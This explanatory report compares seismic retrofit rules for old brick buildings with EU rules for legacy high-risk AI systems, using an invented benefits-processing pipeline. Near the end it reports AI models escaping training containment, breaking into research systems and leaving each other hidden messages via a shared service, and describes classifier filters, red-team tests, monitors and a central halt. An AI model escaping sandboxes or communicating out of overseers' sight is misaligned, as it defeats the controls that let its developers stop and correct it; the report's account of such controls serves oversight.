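Frequent retraining causes a similar difficulty. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the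 system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its list of required properties (such as accuracy and fairness) and its level of performance on them. By that standard, the hospital probably has a new system unless the provider had planned for the fairness constraints and explanations, because they changed the list. This standard is better than looking at accuracy alone, but it would make an improvement in fairness as likely to trigger a costly reassessment as a deterioration, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

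Whatever the standard, an inspector has to choose which earlier version to compare with. Suppose that an office reviews any update that alters more than 2% of decisions compared with the previous version. The vendor issues 12 updates in a year, and each alters 1.5% of decisions. None of them leads to a review. But if each update affects different applications, then by the end of the year the share of decisions that differ from the original system's is:

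12 × 1.5% = 18%

If the office had compared each version with the original instead, the second update would have brought the total change to 3% and triggered a review. An office that checks only the latest change can therefore miss a large cumulative one, just as a city can miss a major renovation if it considers each permit separately.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes the much simpler rule that any change to a system's recorded configuration counts as a substantial modification. That would end most of the arguments, but it would also cover correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt, and it would give the provider of an exempt system even more reason not to change it. The rule makes more sense combined with the paper's other idea, that a claim of compliance should state a confidence level and an expiry date. The expiry date would act as a recurring fixed-date trigger, so it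 would also apply to systems that never change.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with AI in medical devices. Normally a manufacturer needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is impractical for software that improves through frequent retraining. The FDA can therefore approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe the original design, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will make them safely, and monitors the device in use. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA also asks the manufacturer to assess the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

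For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays might get approval for a plan to retrain it for new models of scanner, provided that each version does at least as well as the last on a fixed set of images. The maker could then retrain the program without applying each time, but would have to apply again if it wanted the program to look for a different disease, because a plan cannot change what the device is for.

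The AI Act has a similar provision. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned, assessed and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. But for most listed uses other than biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body approves the plan beforehand. A provider could write a plan so broad that almost no change would count as a substantial modification. Market surveillance authorities would need to read some of these plans for the provision to work as well as the American one.

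Old systems get no benefit from this provision until they go through their first assessment. A regulator could weaken the incentive to leave them unchanged by offering to review an old system early and approve a plan for its future updates at the same time. The owner would give up the exemption but could then improve the system without arguing over each change.

### The agent in the benefits pipeline

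If the office in the invented example were in the EU, its pipeline would be high-risk because it helps to decide who receives public benefits. All four parts are in service before 2 December 2027, so the whole pipeline counts as old under the amended Article 111. If the office added the agent in October 2026, the original cut-off would have required it to determine whether the agent was a significant change to an existing system. Under the amendment it does not have to, because only changes from 2 December 2027 onwards matter.

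As a public authority, the office must still bring the pipeline into compliance by 2 August 2030. A bank that used the same four parts to decide on loans to individuals would also have a high-risk system, but no such deadline.

Suppose instead that the office waits and adds the agent in 2028. Ferrario and Hatherley list a move from decision support to automated decisions as an example of a changed purpose, which requires a new assessment. The agent would probably count as a significant change because it changes human oversight of the system, even if the stated purpose is the same. The office could argue that an official still signs every decision. However, that official used to read a summary and write the decision, and now reads a draft written by the agent. An official with a long queue may start to approve drafts with little checking.

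The office might also argue that the agent is a separate new system and that the older parts are unchanged. The agent would then have to comply at once, while the 2019 scoring model could stay exempt until 2030. This would be a strange result, because the agent uses the model's score in every draft, and the office could hardly show that the drafts were accurate without testing the scores as well. The office or its contractor could also take on a provider's duties for a pipeline whose models came from other companies, because whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider in law.

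Once the agent is running, it can do some new things without those counting as modifications. Nannini and colleagues would allow it to choose among tools on a documented list if the provider had tested and assessed that behaviour in advance. If the agent's model retrained itself on the office's cases without a plan assessed in advance, that could be a substantial modification. The hardest case is an agent that finds unexpected ways to combine its tools, or whose stored memory slowly changes how it handles applications. They recommend saving dated copies of the tool list, memory and rules, and comparing the agent's behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. They conclude that an agent cannot meet the Act's high-risk requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted.

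The benefits pipeline has no original assessment to compare with, but the office can create a substitute before the cut-off. It could run a fixed set of past applications through the pipeline and save the results, along with the prompts, settings and list of tools. It could then repeat the test whenever the language model's provider updated the model. Without such a record, neither the office nor an inspector could reliably tell in 2029 whether the system had changed significantly since 2027.

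## Standards: how safe an old system has to be made

Once a trigger applies, an owner needs to know how much work is enough. California cities required less of unreinforced masonry (URM) buildings than of new ones. Los Angeles described the requirements in its 1981 ordinance as minimum standards for reducing the risk of death or injury, and warned that they "will not necessarily prevent loss of life or injury" or damage to the building.

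Engineers set safety standards by deciding what condition a building should be in after a strong earthquake. Dal Pino, a structural engineer writing in STRUCTURE magazine, describes the usual goals. A California hospital should have only minor damage and keep operating. An ordinary new building may have significant damage, but most occupants should be safe and the owner should be able to afford the repairs. The lowest goal is that the building doesn't collapse, even if it is then fit only for demolition. Dal Pino places the ordinances for unreinforced masonry (URM) buildings somewhere between the last two goals.

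The California Seismic Safety Commission accepted the extra risk because plain brick is brittle and expensive to strengthen. Even a modest improvement was probably worth having. The commission cited a 1983 analysis, based on very limited data, that estimated each occupant of an unstrengthened URM building in Los Angeles had about a 5 in 1,000 chance of dying in an earthquake over the next ten years, about ten times the risk from fire.

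A 1939 California law required public schools built before the state's 1933 rules for school construction to meet the same standard as new ones. Little happened at first, according to Paxton and colleagues, but by 1977 school districts had replaced or retrofitted the vast majority. No school structure that met the rules has even partly collapsed in an earthquake. A government can therefore apply the full standard to old buildings, but California took almost 40 years to do it and had to replace some schools.

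### Braces, anchors and the special procedure

The cheapest useful work secures the parts of a building most likely to fall on people. A parapet, the part of a wall that rises above the roof, sways easily because nothing supports its top. Dal Pino estimates that an unbraced parapet can experience four or five times the sideways force of a braced one. Builders usually run diagonal steel braces from the back of the parapet to the roof, six to eight feet apart. They also tie the walls to the floors and roof, often with steel rods that run through the brick to a plate on the outside. Without these ties, a wall can pull away and leave the floors unsupported.

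In Los Angeles in the 1980s, tying the walls cost about a quarter as much as a full retrofit. A full retrofit also requires an engineer to check that tall, thin walls will not give way between floors, that the walls can resist forces along their length, and that the floors are strong enough to hold the building together. The amount of work required can depend on the local hazard. Under the 2012 edition of the International Existing Building Code, owners in areas of fairly low hazard need only parapet braces and wall ties, while those in the most dangerous areas have to meet all of these requirements.

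Some cities ordered owners to retrofit before engineers had a suitable way to design the work. When Long Beach passed its ordinance in 1971, engineers presumably had to use the 1970 code for new buildings. That code assumed stiff floors and forces that increase with height, but an old brick building has stiff walls and flexible wooden floors, so it moves differently. Retrofits based on new-building codes were often too expensive and too disruptive.

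The National Science Foundation paid for tests to find a better method. *Methodology for mitigation of seismic hazards in existing unreinforced masonry buildings* (1981) describes 194 shaking tests on 20 full-size wall sections, and a companion report describes 139 tests on 14 floor or roof sections. ABK, a California joint venture, set out the resulting method in 1984, and Los Angeles accepted a version of it in 1987.

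Engineers call the core of this method the special procedure. It assumes that the walls carry the ground's movement upwards without making it much stronger, so each storey has to resist the same force relative to its weight. In the older Los Angeles and San Francisco rules, that force was 10% of the storey's weight. Walls may crack and rock as long as they stay standing. The total force the building must resist is usually lower than under a comparable code for new buildings, which saves work. The assumption about how walls carry movement may be too optimistic, because instruments in at least one retrofitted building recorded its walls amplifying the shaking considerably.

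The early lack of a design method may have led some owners to demolish buildings rather than retrofit them. Owners demolished 40% of the listed URM buildings in Long Beach, compared with 23% in Los Angeles and 8% in San Francisco, which did not pass its ordinance until 1992. Paxton and colleagues think better design methods were one reason for San Francisco's lower figure, along with longer deadlines and a larger share of historic buildings. But the early mandates prompted much of the work on better methods. This is a good argument against waiting for a finished standard before requiring anything, which the EU has partly done with its high-risk AI rules.

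### San Francisco's cheaper option

San Francisco let some owners choose a "bolts-plus" option instead of the full retrofit. The city's building code defines this option as anchoring the walls to the floors and roof and bracing any wall that is too tall for its thickness. These owners could skip most of the other strengthening.

A building qualified only if it had at most six storeys, wooden floors, mortar that passed a strength test, and no unusually weak storey or open front. Schools and buildings that held large gatherings were excluded. Two engineers reviewed 66 buildings that inspectors had declared unsafe after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and estimated that only 35 would have qualified.

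Many structural engineers opposed bolts-plus, arguing that the ordinary retrofit code already required only the minimum acceptable level of safety. A study of damage from the 1989 earthquake gives them some support, because it found that partly retrofitted URM buildings did not perform markedly better than unretrofitted ones. But partial work can protect the part it covers. Among the 66 buildings in the San Francisco review, none of the 50 that had complied with the city's earlier parapet ordinance lost a parapet, while three of the other 16 did. These numbers are small, though, and the shaking in the city was fairly mild.

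No damaging earthquake has tested bolts-plus since, and no other major local government in California adopted it. San Francisco also chose not to record which owners used it, so engineers will struggle to tell whether the cheaper standard was good enough, even after the next large earthquake. A regulator that accepts different levels of safety should at least record which level each owner met.

The state commission was happy for cities to set their own schedules, but it discouraged them from changing the technical rules. Small differences between cities' rules raised design costs and caused delays, while slightly weaker rules saved owners little money.

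### How the retrofits performed

The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 was the largest test. Paxton and colleagues report that about 200 of more than 5,800 retrofitted URM buildings in Los Angeles suffered moderate to severe damage. The state commission reports 412 damaged buildings out of about 5,900, about 50 of which needed demolition. The larger count probably includes lighter damage. A panel of experts had expected worse damage than either source reports.

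No one died in the city's URM buildings, but the earthquake struck at 4:30 am, when the streets were almost empty. Many walls of unstrengthened buildings fell outwards and could have killed people on the pavement if it had struck at noon. Most of the 1,400 strengthened residential buildings, which contained 37,000 homes, were fully occupied, and a significant number stood in areas of intense shaking, so the early hour does not explain why no one died inside them. The evidence that the retrofits protected residents is therefore better than the evidence that they would have protected pedestrians.

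*Development of Procedures to Enhance the Performance of Rehabilitated URM Buildings* (Lizundia, Holmes and colleagues, 1997) found that 97% of 5,682 retrofitted buildings were in areas where the shaking was moderate at most, so most were not severely tested. Inspectors had visited only 13% of them. Assuming the uninspected buildings had no damage, the average loss was 1.0% for retrofitted buildings and 1.3% for unretrofitted ones. The difference is small, but the ordinance was meant to save lives rather than prevent damage, and a building whose walls crack but stay up may cost almost as much to repair as one whose walls fall into the street.

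Poor work caused some of the damage. Investigators found that engineers had counted a loose outer layer of brick as part of a wall's thickness, that laboratories had overstated the strength of mortar, and that some drawings did not match the buildings. Many owners had also misunderstood what they were buying. A Baptist church in Los Angeles had spent $250,000 on strengthening its building three years before the earthquake, and its pastor said afterward that they would have to tear it down.

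The August 2014 Napa earthquake damaged both retrofitted and unretrofitted buildings, but the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute reported that no retrofitted building had collapsed, according to *California quake points to research advancements in retrofitting older buildings* (2014). In *Buildings* (2014), a field report written two days after the earthquake, Houston, Azofeifa and colleagues thought most unreinforced masonry structures had done well enough, but saw weak parapet bracing and poor connections between roofs and walls. The earthquake struck at 3:20 am. FEMA's *Performance of Buildings and Nonstructural Components* (2015) estimated that falling debris could easily have killed hundreds if the earthquake had come 12 hours earlier, during a street festival.

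Stronger or repeated shaking would probably expose more weaknesses. In March 2011, after the earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, a team from EERI (2011) found that retrofitted unreinforced masonry buildings varied greatly in how well they had performed. Several connections between walls and floors had failed.

### Grades of guarantee for AI

A California engineer could look up the force that a wall anchor had to withstand. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical threshold for either. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that providers turn each vague requirement into a number, justify it and record it with the test result. Outsiders could then at least see the number and dispute it. But providers have a reason to choose numbers that are easy to meet, so a regulator should set a minimum standard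 for the most serious errors.

The number also needs supporting evidence. A guarantee is a claim about how a system will behave, backed by stated evidence, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. The table lists these kinds from weakest to strongest, with examples from the benefits pipeline.

| Evidence | What the office might claim |
|---|---|
| Documents | The vendor's 2019 manual gives the scoring model's error rate as 3% |
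| Test results | The document reader found the right amount on 980 of 1,000 sample payslips |
| Operating history | The last 30,000 applications included no wrongful refusal caused by the pipeline |
| Enforced limits | The agent cannot refuse anyone, because the payment system requires an official's signature |
| Proof | Whatever the input, the payment script never pays more than the legal maximum |

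A document describes a system as it was when the document was written. Paul and Nandy give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises on credit and looks up answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the chatbot's assessment, its operator updates the collection, and the share of answers containing invented facts rises from 4% to 9%. The model has not changed, and the paperwork still lists 4%.

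Test results are better, but only if the tests resemble real use. The thousand payslips might all be clean scans, while applicants send photographs of crumpled paper. Bloomfield and Rushby are computer scientists who have spent decades on the safety of critical systems such as flight controls. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues that the usual AI tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), give very low confidence because nobody understands in detail how the models work. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds that further training or better prompts will not solve this, and recommends checking the model from outside.

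An enforced limit is one such outside check. If a short piece of ordinary code blocks every unsigned refusal, the office can review that code line by line. The limit also still holds after the language model is updated, because the code blocks the same things whatever the model writes. But this works only for limits that someone can state precisely, such as "no refusal without a signature." A rule like "no unfair refusal" is hard to enforce this way.

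Proof means showing mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It works for ordinary code, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard proposals to extend it to AI systems as speculative. Even if AI makes proofs much easier to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its requirements. The requirements were at fault, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not properly handled the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a proof that the office never overpays would not help someone it wrongly refused.

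Old systems usually lack the stronger kinds of evidence and much of the weaker kind. The vendor of the 2019 scoring model may have lost the training data and the test results. The office probably never wrote down which errors would be unacceptable, and nobody studied what might go wrong when it connected the document reader to the model. The office never had the language model's training records. Paul and Nandy note that EU law does not require it to have them, because the model's provider has to publish a summary of the training content. The office only has to document what it controls, such as the files the model searches. An old system does have years of use, so it's worth working out exactly how much that use proves.

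### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each use of a system has the same probability p of failing, and that one failure makes another no more or less likely. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 10,000, a clean run of 30,000 uses would happen only about 5% of the time. Someone who has seen such a run can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The general rule comes from setting the chance of a clean run to 5%:

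(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The table shows how long the benefits pipeline would need at 300 applications a day and 250 working days a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 working days |
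| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 40 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 40,000 years |

Operating history can therefore support a modest claim about a busy system, but not the kind aircraft makers have to support. Even the modest claim is weaker than it sounds. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, without other information, the chance that a clean run will be followed by another of equal length is only about 50%.

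A clean record can be much stronger evidence when combined with other information. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have studied a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, a system that has run without failures will probably run ten times as long again without one. But an old AI system rarely comes with such a study, so its owner has to rely on the record alone, even though the record proves least on its own.

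The office also has to notice failures, and some people who are wrongly refused never appeal. If only half of the wrongful refusals are discovered, 30,000 applications with no known failure rule out a rate of 1 in 5,000, and the office would need 60,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000. One known failure would also raise the number of applications needed, from 30,000 to about 47,000.

The uses must also be independent. If 500 applicants work for the same employer and send payslips in the same layout, the document reader will probably read all the payslips correctly or all of them wrongly, so those 500 applications are closer to one test than to 500.

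### Why updates and new users restart the count

The calculation assumes that p stays the same. When the provider updates the language model, the pipeline has a new failure rate, and the old record no longer gives a bound on it. The new rate may well be lower, but the office doesn't yet have the data to show that. Suppose the provider updates the model every 60 working days, and the pipeline handles 18,000 applications between updates. Even with no failures, the office couldn't support a claim of 1 in 10,000, because it could only show that the failure rate is below 3 / 18,000, or 1 in 6,000, before the count starts again.

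A new mix of users has the same effect, even if nobody touches the software. Suppose the pipeline fails for 1 in 100,000 employees but for 1 in 500 self-employed people, whose records are harder to read. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, the overall rate is:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.002 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000

If a change in the law then raises their share to 20%, it becomes:

0.80 × 0.00001 + 0.20 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,450

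The failure rate is now almost 14 times as high. The earlier record was accurate, but it described a different group of people. The office should therefore count failures separately for each large group of applicants. An overall figure can also hide a group that the pipeline has always handled badly.

The fixed set of past applications for detecting changes could also shorten the wait after an update. If the set held 30,000 applications with staff-checked answers and fairly represented future ones, the office could test the update in days instead of 100 working days. Checking that many answers would be expensive, and the office would have to keep them out of the data used to train or adjust the model. The test also would not show how officials react to the new version's drafts.

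Before an updated system can be reassessed, someone has to notice the update. Paul and Nandy wrote a set of 43 automatic checks, one of which compares the system's current document collection with the one at its last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. In trials on two company systems, the checks found everything a manual audit had found and took about a quarter of the labour.

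### Old software under existing safety standards

Industries with older safety rules already have ways to deal with software that wasn't built to them. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, covers equipment that depends on electronics or software to prevent accidents. Under this standard, an engineer can reuse existing software in a safety function by showing that its makers followed the standard, by showing that it is "proven in use", or by assessing the original development work and making up for what it lacked.

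To show that a system is "proven in use", the engineer needs documented experience of the same version, in conditions close to those of the new use, with a reliable way of detecting failures. An annex to the standard gives the number of failure-free uses required, based on the same statistics as the 3/p rule. A language model that its provider updates every few months would rarely qualify, but a scoring model unchanged since 2019 might.

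A 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, added a process for "legacy software", which is software that was lawfully put on the market and is still there but lacks the evidence the current standard requires. The manufacturer reviews reports of incidents and near misses, then reassesses the risks of continued use. It lists the missing documents and works out which would reduce risk if produced now. It does not have to recreate the rest, but it needs at least records of tests on the whole system. Finally, it records which version it is keeping and why that is acceptable.

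This is a sensible model for old AI systems, because reconstructing a design document seven years late may cost a lot and protect nobody. The medical standard also covers components of unknown origin, such as an operating system bought from another company. The manufacturer has to state what it needs the component to do and check the supplier's published list of known faults. An office could state what it needs a language model to do, but providers don't usually publish a list of known faults for each version.

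### A safety case for the benefits pipeline

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building it from claims, each supported by smaller claims or by evidence. The people writing the case also record every doubt they can think of, and before they finish they must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

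For the benefits pipeline, the main claim might be that it causes the wrongful refusal of no more than 1 in 1,000 eligible applicants, and that the office corrects those refusals within a month. Four of the smaller claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence the office already has | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The document reader gets incomes right | Caseworkers' corrections since 2022 | Caseworkers may not check every payslip |
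| The reader's mistakes do not distort the scores | None | The vendor trained the scoring model on figures that clerks typed |
| Officials catch bad drafts from the agent | The share of drafts that officials change | Busy officials may sign without reading |
| The office quickly corrects wrongful refusals | Appeal records | Some people never appeal |

The office could answer several of these doubts cheaply. Clerks could retype the figures from 500 payslips to see how many scores change. The office could also put deliberate errors into a few drafts, in a controlled exercise, and count how many the officials catch. Experienced staff could decide 200 randomly chosen refusals again from the original papers, without waiting for anyone to appeal.

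A safety case for an old system can miss hazards because everyone involved already believes the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The type had been in service for more than 30 years and had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed serious fire hazards. Someone outside the office should therefore review the pipeline's safety case, and preferably try to argue that the pipeline is unsafe.

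If the evidence for a claim is still weak, the office can narrow the claim. It could use the pipeline only for employees with ordinary payslips and have caseworkers handle everyone else. San Francisco similarly limited bolts-plus to simple buildings. A regulator could also accept less evidence from old systems with a narrow use and mistakes that are easy to reverse.

The case should also state when it stops being valid. Under California's 1979 law, once an owner had strengthened a building to the city's standard, the city could not list it as an earthquake hazard again for 15 years. That period was reasonable for steel anchors in a brick wall, but the benefits pipeline could change several times a year. The office should review the case whenever the language model, the agent's tools or the mix of applicants changes.

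## Technical changes that can be made to a deployed AI system

If the safety case tests show that the document reader's mistakes seriously distort the scores, someone has to change the benefits pipeline, but the office controls very little of what is in it.

| Change | Example in the benefits pipeline | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits around the model | The agent can save drafts but cannot send letters | The office |
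| Further training, or removal of knowledge | The scoring model learns from figures that the document reader extracted | The vendor |
| Replacement of one part | A new document reader gives its results in the same format as the old one | The office and a new vendor |
| Withdrawal | The office switches off the agent, and caseworkers write the drafts again | The office |

Owners of old systems usually have to start with limits, because they can add them without the vendor's help. Bloomfield and Rushby would start there even with full access to the model. They point out that engineers of critical systems once had the same problem with commercial software and "software of uncertain pedigree". The engineers put simpler parts that they could check around the software, and relied as little as possible on the software itself.

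### Permissions, logs and human approval

Permissions determine which records, tools and networks a component can reach. The pipeline's agent has to read applications, look up addresses and save drafts. If it runs under a caseworker's account, it can probably also change bank details and send letters, because the caseworker can. The office could give the agent its own account, with access only to the applications, the address lookup and a drafts folder. The agent then could not change anyone's bank details, whatever the language model outputs, as long as the account system works correctly.

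Removing permissions that an AI agent doesn't need takes almost no computing, but it can break things. Another program may be using the same account without anyone knowing. A benefits office can log which permissions its agent uses for a month and remove the rest, but the log will not include a task that the agent performs only in April, when benefit rates change.

Logs are worth adding first because they let the office find out what happened and whom it affected, though they don't prevent anything by themselves. They also fill up with personal data, and other systems can come to rely on them without the office knowing.

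Human approval can stop an error that no one thought to write a rule against, but only if the official has time to find it. At five minutes each, 300 draft decisions a day take 25 hours to review, which is more than three full-time officials can do. If a fifth of the drafts are refusals, the office could review only those and spend 25 minutes on each in the same total time. Officials would be much more likely to catch wrongful refusals but less likely to catch overpayments, and some applicants would later have to pay money back.

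### Anthropic's filters

A filter checks what goes into a model or comes out of it and blocks disallowed content. Some filters are a few lines of code, and others are classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

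The researchers first listed permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. For example, the list permitted explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbade explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model then generated example questions and answers on each topic, and software translated and rephrased them to add variety. The researchers trained one classifier to check users' questions and another to check each answer as the model produces it, so that the system can cut off a dangerous answer partway through. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples without changing the model that answers users.

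For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to get past a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and nobody got more than six with about the same detail. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than Anthropic could have accepted in a product.

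The team then built a more practical version, focused on chemical weapons, and ran automated tests with kinds of attack that were not in its training data. The protected model refused more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. This version did not go through the 3,000 hours of human attacks, so the results of that test and the small rise in refusals describe different systems.

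A mistake in the surrounding software made it look as if one tester had completely beaten the prototype. The software kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it. An owner who adds a filter to an old system therefore has to test the connection between the two as well as the filter itself.

The successor system needs less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a light classifier that screens everything and a heavier one that checks whatever looks suspicious. The system judges each answer together with its question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. It uses about a fortieth of the computing it would take to run the heavier classifier on everything, and it refuses about 0.05% of real traffic. Part of the reduction in computing comes from probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity.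 Only someone with access to the model's internals can add a probe, so the benefits office would have to ask its language model's provider for one.

These filters work when people can describe the subject in advance. An unfair refusal letter may contain nothing that a classifier could recognise as dangerous, because the fault is in a number from three steps earlier. If the office did find a suitable filter, and it wrongly stopped 0.38% of the 75,000 applications a year, staff would need to deal with about 285 of them.

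### How much a filter adds

To find out how often a filtered system fails, multiply the model's error rate by the share of its errors that the filter misses. For a model that errs once in 1,000 uses, behind a filter that misses 5% of errors:

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

That would be about four failures a year in the benefits pipeline. But the 5% has to apply to the errors that this particular model makes. Perhaps the supplier tested the filter on a broad mix of errors, while most of the pipeline's errors come from blurred photographs of payslips, which confuse the filter too. If it misses 40% of them:

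0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

The office would then have 30 failures a year. Neither the model nor the filter is worse than its supplier said.

Bloomfield and Rushby want any AI that checks another AI to be demonstrably more reliable than the one it checks, and diverse, meaning built differently enough to make different mistakes. Suppose a filter that misses 5% of errors leaves a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. Adding a second filter that also misses 5%, independently of the first, would reduce the rate to 1 in 400,000, but a second filter from the same supplier that missed exactly the same errors would leave it unchanged.

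The filter's miss rate takes a long time to measure. At one error in 1,000 uses, the pipeline must process 100,000 applications to produce 100 real errors, which takes about 16 months. Suppose the filter misses five of them. With so few misses, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%, which puts the failure rate between roughly 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 9,000. The office could save time by planting errors, but people tend to plant ones that are easy to spot.

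The filter may also raise false alarms. If it flagged 1% of correct results, then in those 100,000 applications it would catch 95 errors and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be genuine. After a few weeks, staff may start to dismiss the flags without looking, and more than 5% of errors would then get through.

### A simple backup for a complex part

When a filter blocks a result, developers must still decide what the application does next. In a well-established design from control engineering, a complex component does the work while a monitor checks that the system stays within safe limits, and a simpler component takes over if the system is about to leave them. Only the monitor, the simpler component and the mechanism that switches to it need strong evidence that they work correctly.

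The Simplex architecture pairs a complex main controller with a backup that engineers understand well. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop it, gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The plane's main flight controller was new and highly optimised, while its backup used control laws from the older 747.

The switch has to happen while the backup can still cope. In the benefits pipeline, the agent writes about 40 drafts an hour. If a monitor checks its work every hour and the switch takes 15 minutes, up to 50 faulty drafts could reach officials first:

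40 × (1 + 0.25) = 50

If officials could safely deal with no more than 20, the monitor would have to run every 15 minutes.

The monitor also needs a limit that a program can check. A simple program can't read a crumpled payslip, but it can check whether gross pay minus deductions equals net pay, or whether someone's income appears to have tripled since last month. Where no such check exists, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running the AI several times on slightly different inputs. For example, the office could submit the same file with a different surname and see whether the result changes. This would multiply the cost of processing each application it tested.

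The natural backup for the pipeline is a caseworker with the original papers. If a manual decision takes 40 minutes, diverting 5% of applications adds ten hours of work a day. Diverting all of them adds 200 hours, which requires about 27 full-time caseworkers. An office that has let most of those caseworkers go no longer has a backup for a serious fault, even if the switch works.

### Adding containment to training under way

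In 2026, OpenAI had to add limits to AI systems it was still developing. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the models went through an internal service for software packages. Agents that were supposed to be separate, each with its own limits, also used this shared service to leave one another messages.

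OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined them one by one. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes stronger isolation for each job, network barriers that should hold even if an attacker breaks into one service, and the removal of risky shared services. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A significant number of jobs were still waiting for the new controls. The company said these measures came with "great cost and delays to frontier research".

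OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. This takes roughly 20% of the computing that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers and has not said how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the monitoring would take about 10% of the company's computing.

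On 20 September, soon after the new controls were introduced, an agent in training got past the containment by using a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

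By November, OpenAI had also built a central halt for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the halt covers every research job that runs a model and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job must repeatedly request permission to continue from the shared software that runs the models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, that software refuses a job that someone has marked for stopping. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If the Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every frontier research job.

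The halt works on old research programs as well as new ones because it sits in software they all share, so nobody had to edit them individually. The benefits office could do something similar by sending all its calls to outside models through a single gateway. But a faster switch would have made little difference on 20 September, because most of the time passed between the alert and the halt. The delay was well over the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting arrangement, in which OpenAI trains frontier models offline. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

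OpenAI added a monitor to a model that works on long tasks. The monitor follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user has forbidden, which a check on single actions would miss. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. Any owner with good logs can easily run the same kind of test. But OpenAI already knew about these cases when it built the monitor, so the test probably overstates how well the monitor would do on new ones.

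### Further training and removal of knowledge

Limits do not fix faults in the model itself. The vendor could instead retrain the scoring model on figures from the document reader, so that it learns to account for errors in those figures. Retraining would correct the mismatch between the model and the document reader better than any filter applied after the score.

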